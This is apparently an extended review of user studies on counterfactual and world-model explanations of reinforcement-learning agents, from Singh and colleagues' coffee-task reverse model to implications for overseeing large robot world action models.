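For example, suppose the agent stands in a doorway (x₁), moves right (a₁), arrives at the stove (x₂), uses it (a₂) and has a coffee (x₃). The forward model learns to predict x₂ from x₁ and a₁, and x₃ from x₂ and a₂. The reverse model learns to predict x₂ from x₃ and a₂, and x₁ from x₂ and a₁.

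The reverse model also works in latent space. Its history summarizes later steps instead of earlier ones, and it uses that history to predict an image code for the previous step. A decoder turns the code into an image, and training penalizes any difference between that image and the real one. To explain a choice, the software gives the reverse model the preferred action and the state that action should have led to, then shows the user the decoded image.

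The paper describes these pictures as what the agent expected, but the agent never uses the reverse model to choose an action. Singh and colleagues argue that an outside explainer would struggle to explain the agent as well as the reverse model does, because the reverse model was trained on the same experience as the agent. That is plausible, but the reverse model can still be wrong about the agent.

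### Would the agent act differently in the pictured state?

The reverse model has no direct access to the agent's preferences. They can only influence it through the training data. Bayes' rule shows how:

Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ) ∝ Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ) × Pr(sₜ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An earlier state is likely if the action leads from it to the later state, if the agent tends to choose that action there, and if the agent was often there during training. Only the middle factor concerns the policy, and since the agent was still learning when it gathered the data, that factor includes choices it would no longer make.

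The last factor can matter most. Suppose someone takes a chair out of the kitchen and also moves the milk, and the agent fails only because of the milk. The closest counterfactual state in which the agent succeeds would have the milk back in place and the chair still missing. The reverse model has never encountered a kitchen without the chair, so its picture will probably restore both, without distinguishing what the agent needs from what was always there.

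Singh and colleagues present the pictured state as one in which the agent would have chosen the desired action, but they report no test of this, so the validity of their pictures is unknown. They could have measured it by recreating the scenes in the game and running the agent in them. The agents in their experiment had learned the task in the original environment, so they would probably have acted correctly in any scene that reproduced it accurately. There is less reason to expect this if the user asks for an action that the agent never takes. RACCER finds no counterfactual state for such a request, but the reverse model would still produce a picture.

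### Coffee made with lava

The 70 participants, recruited online, tried to find out why an agent failed to make coffee or made it inefficiently. The agents worked in a modified version of Crafter, the game that Alabdulkarim and colleagues had disguised with altered pictures. In this study, the researchers disguised the task instead, by including ingredients such as lava and milk straight from a cow and by changing the recipe between tasks. For example, one coffee needed a stove and another needed a microwave.

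Singh and colleagues trained four agents in environments that never changed, then altered the environments and recorded what the agents did. Every participant saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent left the best route and three from random moments. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see. The other 33, the control group, saw only the video and the snapshots.

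To give a diagnosis, participants picked one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

| Change to the environment | With generated pictures | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 10 of 37 (27.03%) | 1 of 33 (3.03%) |
| Essential object moved | 32 of 37 (86.49%) | 11 of 33 (33.33%) |
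| Essential object obstructed | 23 of 37 (62.16%) | 9 of 33 (27.27%) |
| Essential object removed | 31 of 37 (83.78%) | 14 of 33 (42.42%) |
| All scenarios | 96 of 148 (64.86%) | 35 of 132 (26.52%) |

The paper's test of the totals treats all 280 answers as independent, although each person gave four. If some people are better at such puzzles, the test overstates the evidence, but the totals limit by how much. The group with pictures averaged 2.59 correct diagnoses out of four, compared with 1.06 in the control condition. Even if the answers depended on one another as strongly as possible, so that anyone who solved a hard scenario also solved every easier one, the difference of 1.53 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.2 and a p-value near 0.00001.

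The single-scenario tests avoid the problem because each person contributes one answer. Their p-values match those of one-tailed tests, but all four differences would remain significant in two-tailed tests corrected for four comparisons. The generated pictures almost certainly helped people diagnose these failures.

### Spotting the difference

What people learned about the agent from the pictures is less clear. Participants knew that someone had tampered with the environment and had to say how. The control group saw only the altered version, while the other group could compare it with pictures of the original, so part of their task was close to a spot-the-difference puzzle.

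A real snapshot from training might therefore have helped just as much. Olson and colleagues compared generated frames with real ones in Space Invaders, where the real frames were of little use because the ship moved constantly. In a kitchen with a fixed layout, a real picture from the same spot would show exactly what had changed, without neural network errors. The study had no group that saw such pictures, so it can't show that the reverse model was needed. A generated picture would have a clearer advantage where no matching snapshot exists.

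Participants seem to have done more than compare pictures. Removing an object the recipe doesn't need changes the scene in much the same way as removing one it does need, yet 27% of diagnoses were correct when the missing object was non-essential, compared with 84% when it was essential. The generated pictures may have shown the non-essential object less clearly, or people may have noticed it was missing but dismissed it because it had nothing to do with coffee.

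If so, their knowledge of the task misled them in the one scenario where the agent depended on something it shouldn't have needed. Someone checking an agent would especially want to find such a dependence, but 27 of the 37 people shown pictures missed it. In the other three scenarios, people could reason that anyone making coffee would have trouble if an ingredient or appliance were missing, blocked or in the wrong place.

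### An agent built to fail

Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, training them so narrowly on one layout that small changes would make them fail. They call the agents "unnaturally brittle" and explain that they needed reliable failures in a simple environment. This was a sensible way to get clear test cases. Both groups judged the same agents, so the overfitting doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

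But the overfitting probably also made the explanations easier to use. The reverse model was trained on only one layout, so it produced pictures of that layout. If it had trained on hundreds of kitchens, the milk could have been in many places, and the picture might have differed from the real kitchen in ways that didn't affect the agent. Users would then have had to work out which differences mattered. Singh and colleagues also expect the reverse model to do worse when the desired situation is unlike those the agent usually met in training, and suggest more varied exploration to address this.

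All four faults were in the environment, and none of the agents was pursuing the wrong goal, as a Pac-Man agent might be if it fled from ghosts when its user wanted points. Suppose an agent had learned to collect milk and ignore the coffee, and was working in its familiar kitchen. If the user requested a picture of what should have come before the agent used the stove, the reverse model would probably generate that same kitchen. The user would see two nearly identical pictures and learn little about why the agent ignored the stove.

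According to the abstract, the explanations significantly increased people's understanding of the agent's policy. The experiment supports a narrower claim about diagnosing failures, because participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do in a new situation. A follow-up study could remove a different object and ask participants whether the agent would still make coffee.

The study also did not test the use described in the pallet example. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that users could learn to control an agent by changing its surroundings, but the study never had participants change the surroundings and rerun the agent. Doing so would have been a stricter test than choosing from a list. If a participant put back the object shown in the picture and the agent still failed, they would know that the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

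### Higher trust after four failures

After the four scenarios, participants filled in versions of the Hoffman satisfaction and trust scales and the NASA-TLX. The group with pictures reported higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.0036), more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and less workload (p ≈ 0.0001). The trust result is the weakest. The published p-values for accuracy and time match one-tailed tests, and if the trust test was also one-tailed, a two-tailed test would give about 0.07.

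Higher trust would be worrying if it was trust in the agents, since every video showed one failing or working inefficiently. Singh and colleagues had predicted more trust in the agent, but the satisfaction questions were about the "error reports", the materials participants used to make their diagnoses, and at least one trust statement was about "the tool". Someone who took "the tool" to mean the error report had good reason to trust it more with the pictures, because it led to more correct diagnoses. Separate questions about the agent and the report would have shown which one the higher trust applied to.

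The lower workload is easier to accept, although it partly overlaps with the accuracy result. Singh and colleagues took the unweighted average of the six NASA-TLX ratings, one of which is how well people think they performed. A group that solved more puzzles would probably rate their performance better even if the work was just as demanding.

The pictures didn't measurably slow people down. Participants with pictures averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario and those without averaged 3.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with pictures took longer only in the scenario with the non-essential object (4.37 minutes compared with 3.80), and that difference wasn't significant either.

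Unlike in the highway-crash study, better ratings came with much better performance. But participants did not rate their confidence in each diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the pictures also made people surer of their wrong answers. That would be especially useful to know for the 27 people who had the pictures and still missed the non-essential object.

### No second user study so far

As of December 2026, this appears to be the only published user study of explanations for a world-model agent. Nobody seems to have repeated it with agents trained to cope with change, or with agents whose goals are faulty. Zhang and colleagues tested causal graphs with strategy-game players in 2026, but the explanations were of model-free agents.

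Others have planned such studies. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) describes a prototype that lets a DreamerV3 agent continue in its world model until it predicts that it has reached its goal. The user sees the imagined path as a series of pictures, which could reveal that the agent is heading for the wrong goal, a kind of fault that the coffee study did not include.

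Wenninghoff planned one study in which specialists would judge whether an agent could solve a task, and another in which ordinary users would predict its next actions and rate their confidence. The plan did not include testing whether the explanations create false confidence. Neither study appears to have been published. The early prototype had technical problems, including small, blurry pictures and imagined places that changed when the agent returned to them.

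The reverse model doesn't show which part of the agent is at fault, but a later method could help. *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* (Wenninghoff and Schwammberger, 2025) compares an observed run with the agent's predicted states, actions, rewards and values. A mismatch in the states would point to the world model, and one in the rewards to the reward predictor. The paper demonstrates the method on several tasks with clear goals. A user study could test whether people can tell these errors apart, though participants would need to learn more about the agent than those in the coffee study did.

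Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, put an agent's plan into words before it acts. They give the example of a household robot that may be about to carry red wine across a new carpet. Their system, Somniloquy, translates 16 predicted latent states from a DreamerV3 agent into a description of what the agent will do and what will happen. The system learns from descriptions written by a rule-based program with access to the simulator, so it can mention only what that program's designers included.

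To evaluate a translation, Barker and Leonetti ran the plan and compared the translation with a description of what actually happened. They used BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Scores were consistently high in Crafter and more variable in a realistic household simulator. But a sentence that names the wrong object can share most of its words with the correct one, and the object may be what the user needed to know. The comparison also can't separate translation errors from errors in the world model's predictions. The evaluation did not involve human readers.

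Research on latent interventions in world models has also not included user studies. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. It identified directions in the models' hidden states that corresponded to features such as an object's position. Shifting the hidden states along those directions changed the models' predictions in a related way. This is evidence that the models use the information, but the study measured only the predictions and did not test whether a person could learn anything from the changes.

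*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) goes further and tests whether one edit can start a whole alternative future. Its main model encodes two colliding objects in 192 numbers and was trained on both real and altered paths. The researchers restricted their edit to four directions in this 192-dimensional space, then let the model continue on its own. They describe these directions as specific to one saved version of the network, so an explanation built on them might need new directions after each round of training.

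The Space Invaders work by Olson and colleagues is still the closest anyone has come to a user study of latent interventions. An equivalent study of a world-model agent could show people the predicted future before and after a feature is edited, then ask what the agent will do in a real situation where that feature has changed.

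## Which designs improved understanding and which only raised confidence

The table covers experiments that tested counterfactual explanations of agents, or similar explanations such as causal chains, by giving people a task with a right answer. Each result lists the explanation group first and the comparison group second.

| Study | Agent | Explanation | Comparison group saw | Task | Result | Self-report |
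|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues, 2020 | StarCraft II | Causal chains | Gameplay only | Action prediction | 5.5 of 8 vs 4.2 | Better than relevant-variable explanations; trust unchanged |
| *Distal Explanations*, 2020 | StarCraft II, three scenarios | Chains naming a later action | Gameplay only | Next action | 60%, 80%, 81% vs 38%, 62%, 46% | Clearly better than plain chains in one scenario |
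| Olson and colleagues, 2021 | Space Invaders | Redrawn frames | Similar real frames | Flaw detection | 27 of 30 vs 14 of 30 | Everyone in both groups called the explanation useful |
| Frost and colleagues, 2021 | Four-room grid | Clips from unfamiliar states | Random clips | Recognizing real behavior | 36% vs 4% | – |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Pac-Man | Redrawn frames | Original frames only | Strategy identification; agent choice | 1.65 of 3 vs 0.80; no gain | Satisfaction lower |
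| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Grid world; Mountain Car | Policy graph with "what if" numbers | No comparison group | Reading the graph | No comparison | Confidence rose for 29% and 48% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024 | Dragon grid | Reachable counterfactual states (RACCER) | States from GANterfactual-RL | Action prediction; agent choice | 76% vs 71%; no gain | More useful, complete and detailed |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024 | Highway crashes | Action to change, with remedy (ACTER) | Action only | Finding the action; preventing the crash | 43% vs 42%; 17% vs 19% | Confidence and usefulness higher |
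| Gajcin and colleagues, 2024 | Dragon grid | Semifactual states | States from S-GEN | Action prediction | 78% vs 69%, not significant | No difference |
| Amitai and colleagues, 2024 | Highway | Video of the rejected action plus reward bars | Clips only | Strategy identification | 64% vs 31% | No difference |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025 | Room with hazards | Contrasting sentence | Agent's path only | Action prediction | 86% vs 55% | No clear gain over no explanation |
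| Same paper | Crafter | Contrasting sentences | Agent's choice only | Later action | 72% vs 34% | One rating differed |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Coffee task in Crafter | Generated pictures | Video and snapshots | Failure diagnosis | 65% vs 27% | Satisfaction and trust higher, workload lower |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | MicroRTS | Local causal graph | Feature scores | Questions about consequences | 8 of 8 vs 4 of 8 | Only the graph was rated |

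### Did scores and ratings move together?

Scores and ratings both rose in the coffee study and in the action-prediction part of the RACCER study. Both were also higher for the StarCraft II causal chains than for the relevant-variable explanations. Compared with gameplay alone, however, the chains were rated significantly higher on only one of four measures, sufficient detail (p = 0.039).

More often, scores rose but ratings did not, as with the Pac-Man frames, the combination of video and reward bars, and the contrasting sentences in both studies that tested them. The mismatch was extreme in the Space Invaders study, where all 60 participants called the explanation useful, including the 30 who saw real frames and gave fewer right answers afterward than before. Because everyone gave the same answer, their ratings can't be used to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

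In the highway-crash study, participants' ratings rose but their scores did not. The same was true in the dragon-grid study if scores are based on agent choice instead of action prediction. In the policy-graph study, some people became more confident, but nobody tested whether the counterfactuals had made them more accurate. Among the studies in the table, the evidence that counterfactuals raised confidence without improving understanding therefore comes mainly from the highway-crash study, where the difference in confidence was significant only in a one-tailed test.

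Neither measure clearly rose for the semifactual states, or for agent choice in Pac-Man.

Overall, ratings failed to reflect real gains more often than they suggested false ones, but this doesn't show whether people knew when they were wrong. Testing that requires comparing the confidence rating for each answer with whether the answer was right. Amitai and colleagues collected such ratings but report only group averages.

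### Confidence, answer by answer

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, although none of their explanations was a counterfactual. (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and blue ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people recruited online to identify which goal an agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation.

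| Explanation | Correct | Understanding (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 steps' rewards, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants felt they understood the agent's goal almost as well with the next-action sentence as with the video, though their accuracy differed by 24 points. The reward forecast ranked second for accuracy but last for how well participants felt they understood the goal.

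In the published counts, confidence was also only weakly related to accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Nearly all of that gap came from the video. With the other three explanations, confident answers were right 29% of the time and less confident ones 28%. Double-checking only the less confident answers would have caught few more errors than checking the same number at random.

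Towers and colleagues write that earlier studies with Pac-Man agents also found poor performance despite high confidence. This loosely describes the counterfactual study by Huber and colleagues, which reported satisfaction rather than confidence and found that the groups with better scores were less satisfied.

### What did the successful designs have in common?

Length alone does not explain the highway study's result well, although Gajcin and Dusparic suggested that long chains of actions had overloaded people. The StarCraft II chains and the Crafter sentences also covered several steps, and they raised scores. In the Ms. Pac-Man comparison, the two explanations that covered later steps did better than the two that covered only the next action.

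Closeness to the original has somewhat more support. People can compare two pictures more easily if little else has changed. Olson and colleagues searched 25 million steps of play for similar real frames, but some of the frames they found came from a restarted game or had many enemies missing. In the dragon grid, however, people predicted better with one of the two methods even though both were almost equally close to the original (average proximity of 0.99 and 0.98). None of these studies varied closeness alone. In Pac-Man, for example, the closer frames were also more often valid, so either property could have helped.

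The results are better explained by how directly an explanation shows the answer. The largest gains over no explanation were 38 percentage points for the Crafter sentences, 38 for the coffee pictures, 35 for distal explanations in the collaborative scenario, 33 for the video with reward bars, and 31 for the sentence about hazards. Four of these explanations named or pictured what the question asked for, and people could look at the fifth, the video, again while answering. Gains were smaller for the Pac-Man frames, from which people had to infer a goal (28 points), and for the original causal chains, which people had to apply to new clips (15 points). The tasks differ too much to rank the designs properly, but the pattern suggests that some of the biggest gains came from reading the answer in the explanation rather than from learning about the agent.

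In the Ms. Pac-Man comparison, the reward forecast worked much better for the agent that was trying to lose a life (50.5%) than for the others. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that if a test asks what change would make the agent act differently, a counterfactual explanation will often contain the answer, so people have nothing to work out.

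Help with summarizing may also matter. Some Space Invaders participants said the chart of their own answers had changed their minds. One had decided that the faulty agent couldn't see the barriers, then saw from the chart that most of their own answers contradicted this. In preliminary tests, people who could go back to the individual examples or the videos had felt overwhelmed, so Olson and colleagues showed only the chart at that point. The chart was not enough to help the group that saw real frames, though. Showing the same redrawn frames with and without the chart would measure its effect.

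The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. When the comparison group saw no explanation, significant gains ranged from 15 to 38 points. RACCER gained 5 points over another type of counterfactual state, and the remedy in the highway study added nothing to an explanation that already pointed out the decisive action. Space Invaders is the exception, because the rival explanation there was so poor. If the highway study had included a group without explanations, both of its existing groups might have outscored that group, and ACTER would appear to have raised both scores and ratings.

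Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanations, and suggest that this group could read a plain description of the agent's next action. The Ms. Pac-Man comparison included such a description, and the video's 24-point lead over that description is more convincing than its lead over guessing.

### Why better scores did not lead to better choices

The new frames in the Pac-Man study and RACCER's states in the dragon grid raised scores on the first task, but neither helped people choose an agent for a stated purpose.

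Huber and colleagues argue that their participants lacked knowledge of the game. Another, simpler possibility is that participants did not understand the agents well enough. Those who saw the new frames identified each agent's goal about 55% of the time. If success with one agent was independent of success with another, they knew both goals in only 30% of the pairs, compared with 7% in the control condition. If people always chose correctly when they knew both goals and guessed otherwise, they would make 3.3 of the five choices correctly with the new frames and 2.7 without them. With groups of 23 and 30 people, the study would have missed a difference of that size about four times in ten.

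This calculation is rough because knowing one goal is sometimes enough, and because the strict scoring gave no credit to people who ticked the right object along with a wrong one. The group with the new frames also did slightly worse than the control group, so there is no sign of a hidden benefit. Still, the result is weak evidence that understanding a strategy doesn't help people choose.

In the dragon grid, the choice depended on how each agent dealt with walls, but people could predict most moves without noticing this. They also studied the agents one after the other, so they had to compare the second with their memory of the first.

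Summaries of an agent's behavior have a better record of helping people pick the stronger agent. HIGHLIGHTS summaries did this for Pac-Man agents without explaining any of the agents' decisions.

### Are these the right tests?

Hardly anyone needs to predict an agent's next move for its own sake. Researchers use action prediction as a proxy because they assume that people who can predict a system will also work better with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognized.

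In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. In the real task, another 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Of those who saw both explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists (p = 0.01).

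The proxy task therefore missed a difference in accuracy that mattered in practice, and people doing the real task preferred the worse explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a real decision can skip them. Their interviews support this. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through their reasoning probably made them pay more attention.

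The experiment shows why a gain on a prediction test needs confirmation in a task that people would actually do. It involved single decisions about food, so it doesn't show that action prediction misleads researchers who study agents. The coffee study comes closest to using a realistic task, which was finding out why an agent failed.

Action prediction is also hard. In the 2020 strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the combination of saliency maps and reward bars improved people's understanding of the agent but took disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, the people who saw this combination predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. Someone can therefore score low on prediction and still have a fairly good general understanding of the agent.

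Gyevnar and Towers compare several alternatives. Goal prediction suits agents that take thousands of actions, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Predicting an intermediate goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, would be more useful for finding faults, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's intermediate goal. Response time is easy to record but very noisy. For people who work alongside agents, Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring how much the team achieves and how often its members get in each other's way.

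One of their proposals, which suits counterfactual explanations particularly well, is to have people change a situation until they expect the agent to act differently, and then run the agent to check. If the situations were new, people couldn't copy the answer from an explanation. None of the experiments in the table scored people this way.

### Helpful explanations that were not true

A higher score doesn't prove that an explanation described the agent accurately. Most of the redrawn Space Invaders frames and about half of the better Pac-Man frames did not produce the intended action, yet both sets helped people.

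An inaccurate frame can still draw attention to the right object. If a redrawn Pac-Man frame moves a ghost, the viewer may conclude that ghosts matter to the agent. That can be correct even if the agent would not have turned left in that frame. The viewer would be wrong about when the agent turns left, but the test did not measure this. People learned little from the real Space Invaders frames, even though all of them were accurate.

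Checking an explanation against the agent's actions is useful, but a predictor can match an action and still give the wrong reason for it. Two drivers, for example, can brake at the same moment, one for a red light and the other for a pedestrian. This limit applies even to the predictors that Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained, which matched more than 90% of the agent's choices where the influences were strongest.

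False explanations can also affect trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias. Researchers could test the effect of false explanations directly for agents by running the agent in every altered state that participants see, then comparing what people learn from the true examples and the false ones.

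### Small groups and few repeats

Most groups had 20 to 40 people. Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, but exclusions left 23 in the group that mattered most. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many people. The null results for agent choice, semifactuals and crash remedies therefore don't rule out modest benefits.

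Many participants were crowd workers who had little time to learn how an agent behaved. The study with hazards took about 10 minutes, and the Ms. Pac-Man comparison took a median of 14 minutes for 16 questions. In the Pac-Man study, participants earned a 5-cent bonus for choosing the right agent. People with more time and more at stake might learn more from the same explanations, or might need them less.

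There is little evidence about experts. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between prediction scores and experience with StarCraft II (p = 0.45), but their participants rated their experience at only 2.02 out of 5 on average. The eight MicroRTS participants had played strategy games for more than 1,000 hours on average. Eight people are enough to reveal problems with an interface, but too few to measure how much a causal graph improves understanding.

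The Pac-Man, RACCER and highway-crash studies all used one-tailed tests, so they could have overlooked harm wherever the researchers had predicted a benefit.

No other team appears to have repeated any experiment in the table with the same agents and explanations. Amitai and colleagues came closest to repeating their own, since the combination of video and bars also performed best in their second study, which had new participants and a different design. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both of their experiments with an almost identical setup and got the same main results.

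User studies of any kind are uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included a user study. Repeating the experiments should now be easier, because *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* provides GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER in one software library.

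## What the results imply for overseeing world-model agents

The agents in these experiments were small. Most chose among a handful of actions in a game, a grid or simulated traffic, and the only world-model agents had learned to make coffee in surroundings that never changed. An overseer today might be responsible for a much larger one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a 2-billion-parameter successor to the design used in the coffee study. It learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The COViz study summarized each driving agent in four clips of seven steps, which would cover 28 of those actions.

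Many recent robotics systems are world action models, which predict both the robot's next actions and video of what its cameras will see. Runway, an AI video company, offers one called Praxis-1 that anyone can download and adapt. NVIDIA plans to release another, GR00T 2, by the end of 2026, according to its *What Is a World Action Model?*. None of the user studies tested people on a system like these.

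### What an overseer could watch

The simplest option is a decoded rollout, a video of what the agent's model predicts will happen. *GreenWAM* (2026) decodes a robot model's prediction each time the robot replans and compares it with what the camera then records. In successful runs in familiar scenes, the predicted frames typically had about a ninth of the squared error of a baseline that repeated the last frame. In one failed run, the robot left some blocks in the wrong order, as the predicted video had shown it would. In another, in a randomized scene, the prediction did not match what happened. Someone who only compared predictions with the camera footage would have caught the second failure but missed the first, where the model correctly predicted the result of a bad plan.

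An overseer could also ask for a rollout under another action. The model in *DREAMSTEER* (2026) starts from one real camera frame, takes a list of actions and predicts what follows. In one example, a robot toggles a light switch and the light changes in the prediction. Given a different list of actions, the model could show what might have followed from actions the robot rejected, without needing a simulator, which COViz had to reload.

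The third option is a latent intervention, in which the overseer checks whether editing the latent state changes the predicted future and the agent's choice.

People already judge robots by watching generated video. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* describes an evaluation in which eight robot policies acted inside one of the company's world models and people graded them. Runway's examples include a policy that put a red cube in a bowl and one that failed to move a water bottle, and both matched the real runs. But recognizing that a policy failed is easier than working out why.

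### What should carry over from the small agents

Counterfactual explanations should still change as little as possible. Generated video makes that harder because a model that draws random numbers may produce a different background each time. Software can reduce this problem by using the same random numbers for the original and counterfactual rollouts, as *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did when comparing edited and unedited predictions.

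Researchers should also keep testing accuracy instead of satisfaction. In the highway-crash study, people seemed to gain confidence without getting better at diagnosis, so a survey showing that operators are satisfied would be weak evidence that they can find a fault.

Finally, an overseer should verify that the altered situation changes the agent's action. Most of the redrawn Space Invaders frames failed that check, and viewers could not tell. For a robot, the overseer would rearrange real or simulated objects and run the agent. Running it inside its own world model is a weaker check, because the explanation and the test would share the model's errors. An error in one predicted frame can also change the agent's next action and therefore every later frame.

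### When the picture leaves out the reason

Dreamer 4 chooses its actions using "agent tokens", a part of the network that receives the current task and can draw on everything else the model encodes. Hafner and colleagues prevented the rest of the model from drawing on these tokens, so the predicted future depends on the agent's actions and not directly on its task. This stops the model from predicting, for example, that a tree will fall just because the task is to collect wood. But it also means that a video decoded from these predictions might show the agent walking toward a cave without any sign of what it is pursuing there.

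A picture can also lose information about the present. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tried to read task-relevant quantities from several parts of a DreamerV3 agent's latent state. This worked reliably only with the full set of probabilities over possible image codes, not with the single code sampled from them or the agent's summary of its history. DreamerV3 draws its pictures from the sampled code and the history summary, although its decoder may extract more from them than a simple readout can.

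Some robot models choose actions without using predicted video. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a 6-billion-parameter model that learns to predict video during training but skips that step when it acts. It succeeded in 91.8% of simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for two versions that generated the future while acting. A version that never learned to predict video managed 83.8%. Learning to predict video evidently improved performance, but generating it while acting brought no further gain. If someone switched the video back on for an overseer, it would show a future that the action component had no access to.

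Despite this result, models that do generate a future may still use it. *iWAM* (2026) found that the Fast-WAM approach kept up in familiar settings but fell well behind on unseen tasks and environments, where the imagined future apparently matters more. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) describes how researchers can test whether a particular model uses its generated future. They can add noise to it or swap the order of its two parts, then measure how much the predicted actions change. If the actions hardly change, the generated future is a poor explanation of them, however accurate it is.

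*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FutureX that switches on its world model only when a scene is complex enough. An overseer would have no imagined future to inspect for scenes the system classifies as simple, even if that classification was wrong.

### What changes under another action

A rollout under another action is useful only if the model has learned what its actions change. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that a model can meet a common training target while ignoring the action, because the target already contains the action's effect. A basic check is therefore to change the action and see whether the rollout changes. Passing that check is not enough, since *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) notes that tests of whether the action can be recovered from generated video may succeed because the robot's arm moves correctly, even if the object it touches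 does not.

Vakalis measured the problem on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, by giving the robot and the world model the same small changes in action and comparing the real and predicted effects on speed five steps later. Three trained versions of one model encoded the robot's current speed reasonably well, but their predicted effects were less accurate than predicting no effect. The overall predicted change pointed in roughly the right direction, and only the part that determined speed was wrong. That part was also about twice as large as it should have been. A check of how plausible the whole prediction looks could easily miss this error.

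A second family of models did better, with predictions about as accurate as assuming no effect. In another comparison, of five versions of a model called TD-MPC2, the largest had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of what its actions would do. That comparison covered one task, so it doesn't show that larger models are generally worse.

Such errors can make a worse action look better. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) took recorded outcomes and searched for actions that the world model scored as better ways to reach them than the actions that had produced them. It found nearby actions that scored better but ended further from the physical goal. An overseer shown the model's rollout of such an action might conclude that the agent had made a mistake when it had acted correctly.

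Rare accidents are probably the hardest case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures may never appear in the training data. Disagreement between several copies of a model is a common warning sign. In Vakalis's tests, it identified the worst predictions near the training data but became less reliable further from it.

### Bad luck or a bad decision

Even a model that perfectly predicted the average effect of every action would not be enough to determine what would have happened in a particular run, such as the one in the icy corridor that ended in a penalty, if the agent had acted differently.

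*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) illustrates this with a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Suppose currents push east and west equally often. The boat heads east, and the model predicts it will end up 1 boat length east of its start, but it ends up 1.6 lengths east (these numbers are invented). Where would it have ended up if it had headed west?

The model's answer is 1 length west, the average over all possible currents. But in this event the current pushed the boat 0.6 lengths east. It would have done the same on the other heading, leaving the boat 0.4 lengths west of its start. Answering the question about this event requires holding the current and every other hidden factor fixed.

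The paper proves that a model trained only on what happened can't determine on its own what would have happened under a different action, however large the model is. Suppose a hidden factor U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The first action's outcome is always U, while the second action's outcome is U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. Both actions produce outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 in either world, so the records from the two worlds look the same. Yet if the first action led to 0.9, the second would have led to 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. More records don't help because nobody observes both actions under the same U.

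The proposed remedy adds an assumption about physics, namely that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Over a short time, changing the action then has nearly the same effect whatever the disturbance was. If z is the observed outcome, μ(a) the model's prediction for the action taken and μ(a′) its prediction for the alternative, the estimate is

z + μ(a′) − μ(a).

If east is positive, the boat's estimate is 1.6 + (−1) − 1 = −0.4. With this correction, the same models explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes on four simulators, up from 38–46%. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, they reached 90–94% only with sixteen times as much data.

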